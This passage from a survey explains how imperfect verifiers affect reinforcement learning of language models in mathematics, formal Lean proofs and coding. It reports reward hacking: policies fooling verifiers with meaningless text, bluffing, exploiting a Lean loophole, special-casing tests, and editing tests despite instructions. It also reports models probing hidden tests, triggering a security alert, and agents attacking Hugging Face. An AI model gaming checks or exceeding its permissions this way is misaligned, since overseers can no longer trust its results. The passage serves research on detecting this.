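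Another experiment in the paper made the errors depend on the format of the answer. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others, and it always gave the same answer the same verdict. Uncorrected training lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though the verifier was much more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one in every format. Training with the corrections raised accuracy to between 31% and 32%.

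But the corrections can't remove an exploit. Cai and colleagues show that when the verdict depends on some feature besides correctness, such as style, the average update contains an extra term, the covariance between the verdict's weight and the direction that makes the answer more likely. A correction based on two overall error rates leaves this term in place. When superficial features predict the verifier's verdicts, they recommend making it harder to fool as well as applying the correction.

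### How much noise training can tolerate

In some settings, training can tolerate a lot of random reward noise without correcting for it. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for badly formatted replies. They deliberately corrupted the training rewards, then scored the model on 90 other problems using the true test results.

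In their main experiment, the researchers swapped pass and fail for all the answers to a problem at once, with a chosen probability. Training without noise raised the average score from 49% to 89%. Noise rates up to 20% lowered the score by less than one point on average, 25% noise lowered it by 1.4 points, and 30% noise by 2.0 points. Performance dropped clearly from 40% onward. These estimates are rough. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the researchers don't claim a general threshold.

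This pattern arises because reversing all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage. At a noise rate q, the average advantage is therefore 1 − 2q times its clean value, so 60% of the signal remains at 20% noise and 40% remains at 30% noise. At 50% noise, the test results give no information about which answers are better, and the model learns only from the penalty for bad formatting.

Noise that affects answers separately seems to do more harm than noise that affects whole groups. At a rate of 10%, reversing the results of individual answers or tests gave a final score of about 85% to 86%, compared with 88% for reversing whole groups and for no noise. Separate errors change which answers in a group look better than others, and GRPO then divides the noisy rewards by their standard deviation. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, though. Plesner and colleagues also tried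 5% and 30% group noise on GPQA science questions. In both cases the model's best score rose from 54% before training to 60%, the same as without noise, but they ran each setting only once.

This noise was random and changed each time the model attempted a problem, so the policy could not exploit it. The results were less reassuring when language models replaced the unit tests and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87%, three points below the best with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70%, but it fell to 65% by the end of training while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted proportionally more wrong ones. This looks like over-optimisation, although the researchers measured the judge's reward on the training problems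 and the true score on held-out ones, and did not identify a specific exploit.

### Why Llama and Qwen respond differently

Tolerance to noise also depends on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that Qwen models can learn from much less accurate answer keys than Llama models can on some tasks. The researchers corrupted the key for a chosen share of 2,048 training questions by replacing the right answer with the model's own most common wrong answer. This is a harsher test than random noise because, on a corrupted question, the verifier rejects every right answer and always accepts a mistake that the policy often makes.

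When up to 30% of the answers in the answer key were wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a correct key. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains even with 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models got worse on the same subjects once half the answers were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph problems, which are rare in training data.

Llama's training reward on mathematics rose almost equally fast with clean and corrupted answer keys, which suggests that it was memorising answers, right or wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's reasoning often did not support its final answer even when that answer was right. They attribute the difference between Llama and Qwen2.5-Math to earlier training, which for Qwen2.5-Math included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. When they trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on worked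 reasoning, it could learn from a key in which 70% of the answers were wrong. Training on worked reasoning alone was not enough at that noise level.

Results from Qwen on mathematics are hard to generalise. Rahman and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues (2025), which reports that random or incorrect rewards sometimes work as well as correct ones, but that techniques that work on one model family often fail on others. In the algebra above, a random reward has equal TPR and FPR, so it gives the policy no information about which answers are right. If a model improves anyway, the improvement must come from something else, such as existing abilities that almost any training would bring out. A Qwen model's success with a noisy verifier is therefore weak evidence that the verifier was good enough. According to Plesner and colleagues, Zhu and Kang disputed the finding in a 2026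 rebuttal, arguing that noise does harm this kind of training.

### Rules and model-based verifiers

Developers have to choose between rule-based verifiers, which reject many right answers, and model-based verifiers, which a policy can learn to fool. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, first on a fixed set of 8,000 answers and then in training. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels and agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

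The rules accepted almost no wrong answers but missed many right ones, the pattern that Gupta and Joshi's survey describes. On the hardest dataset, they recognised only 78% of a strong reasoning model's right answers. They missed more right answers from strong models than from weak ones, partly because strong models solve problems whose answers are harder to match. False negatives can therefore become a bigger problem as training improves the model.

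Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid verifier, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. Training with the rules alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. Training with the hybrid, using an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, raised it to 57.3% and took about a quarter longer. On a general science dataset, where the rules accepted only 47% of right answers, the hybrid beat the rules alone by 3.6 points.

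The researchers next fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. On the answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were right, up from 68%. But the more accurate verifier made training worse. After about 450 iterations, the reward suddenly rose, while GPT-4o's score for the same policy diverged from it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit trivial or meaningless text that the verifier accepted. The best version of the policy, from before the collapse, reached only 55.6%, barely more than with rules alone. The two-strategy calculation predicts this long normal period followed by a sudden change when an exploit starts out very rare.

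Accuracy on a fixed set of answers did not reveal the weakness because those answers came from models that had not been optimized to fool the verifier. To look for weaknesses directly, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of fake answers and tested them on many verifiers. Fine-tuning had raised the success rate of one type against their small verifier from 22% to 35%. Larger models were generally harder to fool, but size did not reliably protect them. The fakes succeeded 12.0% of the time on average against Qwen2.5-Math-72B and 1.2% against the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B.

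The original small model was also easy to fool in these tests, although the policy never exploited it in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the exploits, so a stronger policy could still exploit a verifier that a weaker one didn't.

The two most robust verifiers give a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. They accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in the main categories. When the researchers trained a policy with the larger of the two, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score throughout training. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives a fake answer more opportunity to influence the verdict, but this remains a hypothesis because the verifiers also differed in their training.

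### Guessing and bluffing

Even a verifier that grades every answer accurately can reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, it earns 0.05 on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Guessing can never earn less than abstaining, so training doesn't encourage the model to say it doesn't know.

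With a penalty λ for wrong answers, a guess that has probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the policy should answer only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. But a large penalty can teach a model to say it doesn't know answers that it does know. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this reward on grade-school mathematics with a small Qwen model that was right 70% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when the penalty is about 2.3. The model kept answering after training with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up saying "I don't know" to nearly every problem.

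In their main experiments, a model judged whether a program had a bug, and a checker could confirm only one of the two answers. If the model answers "buggy" and gives an input on which the program fails, running the program confirms the bug. No finite set of tests can confirm the answer "correct". In the experiments, "correct" always earned a reward b, even for a buggy program, and "buggy" earned r if the counterexample worked. On a buggy program, bluffing with "correct" therefore earns b, while an honest attempt earns p·r on average, where p is the chance of finding a valid counterexample.

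As a rough rule, training favours honesty when p·r is greater than b. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on two code models, on the mathematics task and on logic puzzles in which a model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. No run with p·r above b ended in bluffing or, on the mathematics task, in false claims of ignorance.

Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed mostly honest, because the model got better at the task. In four training runs on one set of logic puzzles, p·r was set at 95% of b. Honesty fell at first, but the share of valid attempts rose from 77% to about 86%, so honest attempts earned more reward than bluffs, and the model ended up honest on 68% to 85% of the relevant puzzles. Another four runs replaced the checker with a lottery that gave the same average reward at the start, whether or not the attempt was valid. All four ended in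 bluffing. Two rewards with the same initial average can therefore produce opposite results, depending on whether getting better at the task increases the reward.

Too large a reward for the honest answer causes the opposite error. When p·r was three times b, both code models learned to find bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. A better approach was to start with a large reward and reduce it after the model had improved. On harder logic puzzles, this kept the model at least 67% honest at a reward level that, when used from the start of training, had reduced honesty to between 4% and 15%.

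In the logic puzzles, the models that had learned to bluff still represented the right answer internally. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier to read the right verdict from the model's internal activity. After ten models had collapsed into bluffing, its scores still separated the two kinds of puzzle almost perfectly.

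## Can a model be rewarded for a wrong result in formal mathematics?

Formal mathematics has the most reliable verifier that developers use to train language models, but a model can still earn a reward for a result nobody wanted. The verifier is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Much of the research on language models in this area uses Lean.

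A Lean author writes a formal statement and builds a proof from tactics, which are commands that each carry out part of an argument. Lean expands the tactics into a complete proof in a basic logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, even if the proof is strange or unreadable.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used this check as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy generated 32 candidate proofs of each theorem, and each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not.

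However, the kernel's guarantee covers only one step of the process, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman explain in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026). Someone first has to translate the problem into a formal statement, and other software has to pass the proof to the kernel and report the verdict. An error in either of these steps can lead to full reward for a result that doesn't solve the problem. A valid proof can also be of no interest, for example because the problem as written was trivial.

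### Mistranslated statements

One problem in FormalMath, a set of 5,560 problems written in Lean, concerns a sequence of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. For every positive whole number n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. The sequence begins 2, 2, 6, 12, which fits, but a general proof takes some thought. With the names changed, the Lean statement is:

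```
theorem divides (s : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ k : ℕ, ∑ d ∈ k.divisors, s d = 2 ^ k) :
    ∀ k : ℕ, k ∣ s k
```

The second line is the assumption about the sums, and the third is the conclusion. The translator left out the word "positive", and Lean's natural numbers, ℕ, start at 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so for k = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The assumption therefore implies that 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof only needs to set k to 0. The same proof would show that k never divides s k. The kernel is right to accept the proof, because no sequence satisfies the assumption, which makes the theorem vacuously true.

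Other mistranslations make a true statement false. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so its library assigns values by convention where an operation would otherwise be undefined. For example, 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers, and 2/0 is 0. In another FormalMath problem, M is the set of all numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is contained in N. In the Lean version, however, b² − 4b is 0 when b is 1, 2 or 3, so N no longer contains 2. Since 2 is in M, the statement is false and no prover can prove it.

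A policy learns nothing from a false statement, because every attempt to prove it fails. But it earns a reward on a vacuous statement by finding the contradiction in the assumptions, which could teach it to look for faults in other problems' assumptions. DeepSeek trained its provers only on problems that an earlier version of the model could solve. That filter removes false statements, but it keeps a vacuous one if the model can find the contradiction.

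To see how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for known hazards, and ran them on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems including duplicates. The programs gave 4,833 warnings, many of which may be harmless. In 398 cases they also produced a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample to the theorem. More than half of these cases came from ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released. Of the ProverBench cases, 199 involved axioms that a solver could cite instead of proving anything.

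A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. In a test on 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the mismatches, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person still has to decide.

Defects in problem statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with proven defects. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Correcting the statements in ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, lowered scores because some of the uncorrected statements were easier than the textbook problems they came from.

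### Proofs that never reached the kernel

The best-known fault in the software around the kernel was found through DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which DeepSeek released in two sizes, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from an undergraduate competition, the small model appeared to solve 13 problems that the large one hadn't, which raised the combined total from 49 to 62 out of 658. In its report, DeepSeek presented this as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning, and noted that the small model often used Cardinal.toNat, a function that converts the size of a set into a natural number.

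Users of the Lean community's online chat became suspicious within a day of the release. In the thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, which Jiang started in 2025, one user pointed out that both of the small model's example proofs used a tactic called `apply?` and proved almost nothing else.

This tactic searches Lean's library for a theorem that would complete the current step. If it finds none, it inserts a hidden placeholder so that a human author can carry on working. Authors can also insert such a placeholder themselves by writing `sorry`, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. In Lean 4.9.0, the version that DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear:

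1. `apply?` found no suitable theorem and inserted a placeholder without reporting an error.
2. Cardinal.toNat caused a mismatch between universe levels, which Lean uses to keep track of how large its types are.
3. The mismatch made Lean abandon the theorem before the kernel checked it, and before the usual warning.
4. Lean reported no error, so DeepSeek's software counted the theorem as proved.

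The kernel never received the proof, so it made no mistake. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three published proofs with this fault: two of the small model's PutnamBench solutions and one for miniF2F, a set of competition problems. He also worked out that lean4checker, a standard check that sends finished proofs through the kernel again, would have missed the fault because Lean had saved no finished proof. Another standard check, the command `#print axioms`, lists the axioms a theorem depends on and would have exposed the fault by returning an error that the theorem didn't exist.

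Reinforcement learning probably explains why the small model often used the trick. DeepSeek trained that model with the same reward of 1 for every accepted proof, so the trick would have earned full reward if the training software had the same fault. The three proofs alone aren't enough to tell how often this happened during training, or how many of the 13 extra solutions were wrong.

Lean 4.20.0 fixed the fault, but old versions stay in use because benchmarks and training software depend on them. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports another case from the small DeepSeek model, on a problem from the 1997 Putnam competition. The proof used `apply?` after two legitimate tactics failed. It passed a scan for the word `sorry`, but listing its axioms revealed the placeholder, and the proof no longer compiled when `apply?` was removed.

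### Auditing Lean proofs

The Lean community has since released a stricter checker called comparator, which allows only a conservative set of axioms and bans risky tactics such as `native_decide`. This tactic runs compiled code and accepts the result, so anyone who relies on a proof that uses it has to trust Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel. Compiler bugs have already led to "proofs" of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that developers use the strictest available checks during training as well as in the final evaluation, because a prover trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole it finds.

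A prover might also change the theorem into an easier one. *Magenta* (2026), a system that combines informal reasoning with Lean proofs, therefore gives its prover a fixed theorem. A candidate fails if it alters the theorem or if a checking tool called SafeVerify rejects it.

*ProofGate* inspects a proof's axioms, looks for banned tactics, tries to refute the statement being proved, and estimates how well that statement matches the original problem. Its developers audited 635 published miniF2F proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B. They found no placeholders, and no axioms beyond the standard ones and those needed to trust the compiler. The audit covered 438 DeepSeek proofs, but DeepSeek had reported solving 439 miniF2F problems, so the faulty proof may already have been removed. The result still suggests that the fault affected very few of the published miniF2F proofs.

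### Valid solutions to the wrong Erdős problem

Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for Problem 124. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the formal statement was weaker than what Erdős intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

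*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, shows how often this can happen. The team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, and a model inside the agent checks them. The agent returned 212 solutions as potentially correct. Mathematicians reviewed these and reached a clear verdict on 200.

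| Verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Valid for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

If someone had translated these solutions into Lean with the same readings of the problems, the kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed arguments and accepted the other 63. Of those 63 proofs, 50 (79%) would have answered the wrong question because they relied on a misreading of the problem.

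That share is so high partly because the problems are hard. Correct solutions to the intended problems are rare, so even occasional misreadings can account for most of the valid proofs. The same happens in best-of-N sampling with a weak policy. On textbook exercises, where a model can usually solve the intended problem, misreadings should account for a much smaller share.

Most of the misreadings happened because a technical term had more than one accepted meaning and Aletheia hadn't seen the definitions on Bloom's site. "Convolution", for example, refers to different operations in different areas of mathematics. In other cases the site's copy of a problem contained an error or left something out. For Problem 75, the site's copy matched Erdős's paper, but the paper stated the problem wrongly. Feng and colleagues learned this only by consulting outside experts.

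An unintended reading can be hard to spot even in a famous problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems with a benchmark in Lean, rejected Vaught's conjecture as a candidate. The conjecture rules out certain infinite sizes for the number of different countable models a logical theory can have. The version that the collection had taken from another source follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, a separate assumption under which none of those sizes exist.

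Even the 13 solutions to the intended problems added little to mathematics. Nine of the answers were already in the literature, and the experts judged that none of the other four would justify a research paper by itself. One of the nine, Problem 397, is close to a question from a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says that mathematicians generally regard the Erdős problems AI solved around this time as low-hanging fruit. Lean can't check whether a theorem is new or interesting, so a reward based on Lean alone is the same for a routine exercise as for a discovery.

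The study doesn't give Aletheia's success rate at proving open problems. As *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, dividing 13 by 700 would mix new proofs with old ones found in the literature, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

### Answer keys for very hard problems

Most training on mathematics uses an answer key, which takes less work to produce than a formal proof. Keys for grade-school problems such as those in GSM8K contain few serious errors, but the error rate was far higher in FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve.

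In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch released a new version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 338 problems remain. The reference site systems-analysis.ru lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of the original 350. According to the site, the new version changed problem statements as well as how answers are evaluated, so the 42% isn't the share of wrong answers in the answer key.

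The experts missed these errors during vetting because checking such an answer can take nearly as much work as solving the problem. On problems this hard, when a strong model's answer differs from the key, the key may well be wrong.

A wrong reference answer does less damage in a Lean statement than in an answer key. With an answer key, a model that makes the same mistake as the key's author earns the full reward. A Lean theorem that states the wrong answer is usually false and so has no proof. The model then can't earn a reward for repeating the mistake, although it also can't earn one for finding the correct answer.

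### Proofs in ordinary language

An answer key isn't enough to grade a proof, and Lean can't yet replace ordinary mathematical writing. Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a model that has to work formally can't easily build on the rest. Some developers therefore train language models to grade informal proofs. This is harder than comparing a final answer with a reference, and models make mistakes even in that comparison.

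*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes one such system. DeepSeek trained a verifier to read a proof and identify problems in it. If training rewarded only the overall mark, the verifier could be rewarded for correctly marking down a bad proof even if it cited faults that weren't there. DeepSeek therefore added meta-verification, which checks the verifier's criticisms. According to the paper, this greatly reduced the number of invented faults.

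DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a proof generator, which learned to look for faults in its own proofs and fix them before submitting a final version. As the generator improved, its proofs became harder to check, so DeepSeek used more computing power to verify them. The extra verification produced labels for new proofs without human marking, and DeepSeek used those labels to improve the verifier further.

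The system did well on competition mathematics, but once models produce the labels, nothing outside the loop corrects errors they share. If the verifier and the check on its criticisms both miss the same kind of gap in a proof, the new labels won't reflect it, and the generator can learn to leave such gaps. By contrast, the Lean kernel applies the same rules to every proof and doesn't learn from the prover's output.

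The Erdős study gives a rough idea of how well such checks work on research problems. Aletheia's verifier belongs to a different system, but it also checks proofs written in ordinary language, and more than two-thirds of the graded solutions it had accepted were fundamentally flawed. It was still useful because it spared the mathematicians from reading 488 other responses.

Human experts don't always agree on informal proofs either. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Problem 1051. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because it cited "standard comparison theorems" for one important step without giving details. They still disagreed after discussing it. In Lean, the prover would have had to fill in that step.

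Formal checking remains much stronger than any of these alternatives. Its weak points are the statement and the surrounding software. A statement is short, and a person who has checked it once can rely on it for every proof a model submits. A software fault may affect many proofs, but one correction removes it for everyone who updates. An informal proof can go wrong at any line, so someone has to read each new proof in full.

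### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent releases show how much this difference matters when a model produces more mathematics than people can read. In August 2026, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from an internal version of its model Astra, which also wrote a Lean proof of each one.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, all produced by an unreleased model. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Only some of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

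OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae reported in *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) that a sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims. The kernel would reject a proof that depended on such a sign error.

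At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still reported three withdrawn manuscripts, and a Lean proof for about 42% of the main results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the work to be correct or fixable, but also expected some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Three withdrawals out of 722 are therefore weak evidence of the true error rate, because the number of errors found depends on how many of the remaining proofs specialists have read closely.

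That reading is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If such a paper has a Lean proof that passes a strict audit, a specialist can confirm the result without following the argument, by checking that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim.

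## How do models pass software tests without doing the task?

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs that the suite's author chose, whereas Lean's kernel checks that a proof covers every case of a theorem.

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a number of 12-packs of soda and a number of cans drunk, and returns the number of cans left. There are three tests: 3 packs and 22 cans should give 14, 1 pack and 5 cans should give 7, and 2 packs and 24 cans should give 0. A correct program computes 12 × packs − drunk. This one passes too:

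```
def cans_left(packs, drunk):
    answers = {(3, 22): 14, (1, 5): 7, (2, 24): 0}
    return answers.get((packs, drunk))
```

A program can pass three tests by looking up the tested cases in a table, while returning nothing useful for any other input. This is called special-casing, and it earns the same reward as a correct program. Adding tests only makes the table longer. Two 32-bit integers have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible combinations, so a computer running a billion tests per second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

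A small sample of tests can still be good evidence that a program works if the program's author hasn't seen them. A program that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs passes 30 randomly chosen tests only about 4% of the time. But that calculation doesn't apply to a program written to fit the tests, such as a lookup table of the expected outputs, which passes every time even though it is wrong on almost every other input.

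Weak tests also pass programs that attempt the task but get it wrong, and this limited best-of-N sampling on HumanEval. Special-casing differs because the program doesn't attempt the task. A model working as an agent, with permission to run commands and edit files, has other ways to pass, such as changing the tests.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

When a model's program passes its tests, it is often hard to tell whether the model solved the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. A model could pass that test by adding a line that returns "false" for 7. Because a model can pass these tasks only by violating the instructions,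 the share it passes is its cheating rate, and the ideal is zero.

The researchers used 103 hard algorithmic problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified. Each problem has two altered versions. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of one test. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy that contradicts it. For the SWE-bench problems, the researchers confirmed that both the original human fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

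The models could read and edit the tests and submit several times, with feedback on failures. They were told not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. All three models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe newer ones.

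The models differed more in how they cheated than in how often. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to. GPT-5 and o3 did this too, but they also wrote special cases for the tests or changed how the program compared values.

Zhong and colleagues report that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy. One possible reason is that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the software, which is harder to get in a complicated project.

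### Tests that reject correct programs

Impossible tasks also occur by accident. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three software engineers review each candidate problem, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found that at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had serious flaws that caused the tests to reject working solutions. The rate among the other 362 could be much lower, because OpenAI chose the 138 for their low success rate.

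In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and passed only solutions with particular details. The task in one problem was to make a program read type hints (notes in code about what kind of value a variable holds). Its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. A further 5.1% of the problems had other flaws.

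A model can sometimes pass a broken task by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the software's release notes. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix or specific wording from the description for at least some problems. The resulting code may work, but a pass obtained this way is weak evidence that the model could fix an unfamiliar bug.

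OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken overall. Most of the flaws again made correct solutions fail, but some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The agents named insufficient testing as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%.

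The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The agents judged about 23% of the tasks to be broken for reasons other than weak tests. A model that passed every other task but none of these would score about 77%, so the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. A strict test can accept some correct solutions, and the model might have guessed the unstated details, worked them out from nearby code or remembered them.

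These audits covered benchmarks, but training tasks drawn from similar software histories are likely to have similar flaws. If a test rejects every honest solution, all the honest attempts in a GRPO group earn zero. The policy can then learn only from attempts that passed some other way, including hacks.

### How cheating changes a measurement

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

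METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In some cases, it tried to learn about a task's hidden tests or expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

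| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. The two larger estimates also far exceed the length of the longest tasks in the set. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement, and used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

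*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports similar behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Every model that AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter as well as ability. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In one evaluation that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, the model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert.

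*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR's finding that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 mostly joined in to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked.

### Does reward hacking lead to other misbehaviour?

A model that learns to hack one set of tests may also learn to misbehave more broadly. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) links reward hacking to "emergent misalignment", which is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on something narrow. The reward hacking arose in the kind of reinforcement learning that a company uses to build its products.

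The experiments gave models information about possible exploits, either by describing the exploits in the prompt or by first training the models on artificial documents containing facts about the testing software. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) later copied both methods. These methods make hacks easier to study, because a model is more likely to try an exploit it already knows about, but they also make it harder to tell how often models would hack the tests without the hints.

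Later work supports the narrower claim that hacking spreads to other coding tasks. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to hack in a small test environment also hacked on HumanEval and LeetCode programming problems. They did so less often on LeetCode, where the problems are harder.

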